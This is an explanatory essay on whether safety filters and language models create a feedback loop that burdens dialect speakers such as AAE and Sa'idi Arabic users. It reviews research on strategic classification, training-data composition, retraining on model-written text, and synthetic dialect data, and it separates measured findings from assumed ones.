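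Suppose a filter scores messages from 0 to 1 for how harmless they look, and harmless messages score 0.5 or above before any rewording. People who find rewording easy will raise a score by up to 0.3 to get a message through, and people who find it hard will raise it by up to 0.1. The right threshold would be 0.8 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. If the company compromises on 0.7 for everyone, the filter passes harmful messages from the first group that started between 0.4 and 0.5, and blocks harmless messages from the second group that started between 0.5 and 0.6.

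Hu and colleagues prove that subsidizing the second group's rewording can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the company wants to pass every harmless message, so it sets the threshold at 0.6. It then offers a rewriting tool that halves the second group's effort, and they become willing to raise a score by 0.2. The company can now move the threshold to 0.7 and still pass every harmless message. In the second group, a message that starts at 0.65 used to pass unchanged, but now its writer has to reword it. Someone who starts at 0.55 has to raise the score three times as far, which takes 1.5 times the effort even with the tool. The first group also has to reword more, so only the company gains.

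Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the "social burden" on a group as the average cost, for members who deserve to pass, of doing just enough to pass:

$$B_g(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c_g(x,x') \;\Big|\; y=1\Big]$$

Suppose a group's burden is the average effort its members spend rewording harmless messages until a safety filter accepts them. If rewording takes group *b* κ times as much effort as group *a*, and the groups' harmless messages are otherwise alike, the gap between their burdens is (κ - 1) times group *a*'s burden. For example, measuring effort in time, if κ is 3 and a stricter filter raises group *a*'s average from 2 seconds to 5, the gap grows from 4 seconds to 10.

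A gap can also arise when adapting is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in job applications. Both careless applicants and careful non-native speakers make more of them, so a classifier that learns to penalize errors will underrate the careful non-native speakers. A classifier could misjudge habitual *be* in the same way. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. The gap in burden grew as the researchers raised the lender's threshold, although they assumed, rather than measured, how hard it is to improve a score.

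Both papers assume that people know the rule and respond in their own interest. Chatbot users can't see the threshold, and they may reword a message even when the filter would treat both versions the same. Neither paper models how people's language changes what the next classifier learns. Still, the results suggest one way a filter could get harsher over time. If people disguise harmful messages and the company responds with a stricter filter, the extra burden will be greatest for harmless users who find rewording hardest.

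### Measured links and assumed ones

The link from training data to errors has the best evidence. Kim and colleagues produced a flagging gap by leaving dialect out of a filter's training data, and nearly closed it by making dialect 1% of the data. For language models, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Québec French. The researchers removed one kind of text at a time and repeated the others to keep the total the same. Removing 15.4 million tokens of Québec literature lowered the model's score on regional expressions from 33.7% to 28.3%. Removing a Wikipedia collection twice that size made no difference, so the kind of text removed can matter more than the amount. Grammar scores barely moved in any of the tests.

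Eida and colleagues gave five models 134 sets of matched sentences. Four of the models assigned the highest probability to the version in Cairene, Egypt's prestige dialect, about 80% of the time, even though the sentences came from a collection of Sa'idi text. When Cairene ranked highest, Sa'idi still ranked above a nonsense version in about 90% of cases, so the models had learned something about Sa'idi. Sa'idi is scarce online, which would explain why Cairene ranked higher, but the researchers didn't vary the amount of Sa'idi in the training data.

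| Link in the loop | Status |
|---|---|
| Less dialect in training makes a filter err more on dialect | Measured in one small filter, by Kim and colleagues |
| Less dialect in training makes a language model worse at it | Measured for Québec expressions, but not for AAE |
| Errors make users leave | Simulated from survey answers, by Hashimoto and colleagues |
| Errors make chatbot users standardize their writing | Assumed, with indirect support from voice assistants |
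| Standardized messages leave less dialect for the next model | True by arithmetic if developers train on those messages |
| The worse model makes still more people standardize | Assumed |

### What could break the loop

Some researchers worry that models trained on machine-written text will gradually lose rare forms. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) points out that rare forms are often what make a dialect distinctive, and *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) warns that such losses could become permanent. But Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that a steady supply of fresh human text prevents this under certain conditions. If a fraction *s* of each round's data comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh, then

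$$P_t - P^* = s^t\,(P_0 - P^*)$$

where *P\** is the pattern of words in the fresh text and *P* with a subscript is the model's version of it after that many rounds. Even if 90% of the data is machine-written, only about 12% of the original difference remains after 20 rounds.

The proof requires that every kind of context stay in the data and that the fresh text not change. A shift toward standardized language violates the second condition. If AAE speakers write to chatbots in Standard English, *P\** becomes more standard, and retraining brings the model closer to it.

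Old text slows the process because, as Hardt notes, developers rarely discard data. Even if nobody wrote in AAE again, its share of a growing collection would not halve until the collection had doubled.

Developers can also collect dialect data deliberately. A filter may need only a few dozen examples, but Kou and colleagues found that getting a chatbot to *reply* in dialect takes far more. Data collected under a broad label such as "Egyptian Arabic" can also miss the speakers who most need to be included. NileChat, one of the models Eida and colleagues tested, had extra training on Egyptian Arabic. It favored Egyptian Arabic over the formal standard, but it still favored Cairene over Sa'idi about as strongly as most of the other models did.

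Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, measured how well synthetic dialect, which is cheaper, substitutes for real Korean dialect. Training on 26,600 synthetic examples gave 63.7% of the improvement in comprehension that 8,600 real ones gave. That share was 91.2% for identifying a speaker's region and 72.4% for writing dialect that resembled a human version.

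The synthetic data scored 119.3%, higher than real data, on a measure based on a list of regional words, but the program that made the synthetic text could produce every word on that list. Han then withheld a fifth of the dialect forms from the program and scored the model on those alone. The model's recovery on a measure of how dialectal the text was fell from 91.8% to 8.1%, while scores that didn't depend on the list barely changed. The model had mostly learned the forms that the program inserted. Synthetic text can therefore keep known features of a dialect in the data, but someone has to record the other features before a program can insert them.

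The same caution applies to *DialectLLM* (2026), in which training on generated dialogues raised accuracy from 30% to about 90% on a benchmark built with the same system. Generated AAE also tends to be stereotyped and more cheerful than what people write, according to *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*. Synthetic dialect may still be good enough to teach a model to understand speakers. *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (2026) reports that speech made by having a standard voice read machine-written dialect was useful for training, even though it sounds non-native.

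Models also learn a lot about a dialect from standard text. AAE shares most of its words and grammar with Standard English, and GPT-5.5 answered most of the AAE questions correctly. It did so even though AAE is rare in every open training collection that researchers have searched, though OpenAI's own data could be different. If most of a model's ability in AAE comes from Standard English, losing some AAE text from the training data should do limited damage, which would keep the gain low.

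The transfer isn't complete, though. Yang compared the changes that different texts would make to a model during training. The changes from an AAE question and its Standard English version were less similar than those from two unrelated Standard English questions. Part of this difference may be unavoidable, because the model was learning to predict the words themselves, and the two versions use different words. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026), which uses dialects to test classifiers trained only on standard text, also found that dialect was generally harder for the underlying models to predict.

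Finally, the loop works only if developers train on what users type. Web collections such as C4 contain text that people wrote for other people to read, and some later training uses tasks with checkable answers, and those tasks don't have to come from users. The less a developer relies on chat logs, the less a shift in those logs can affect the next model.

General progress in language models hasn't closed the accuracy gap for AAE, but there is no clear sign that a feedback loop is widening it. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap was slightly smaller for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-4o in percentage points but larger in relative terms, and the two tests differ too much to establish a trend. A constant shortage of AAE in the training data could produce a lasting gap without any feedback from users.
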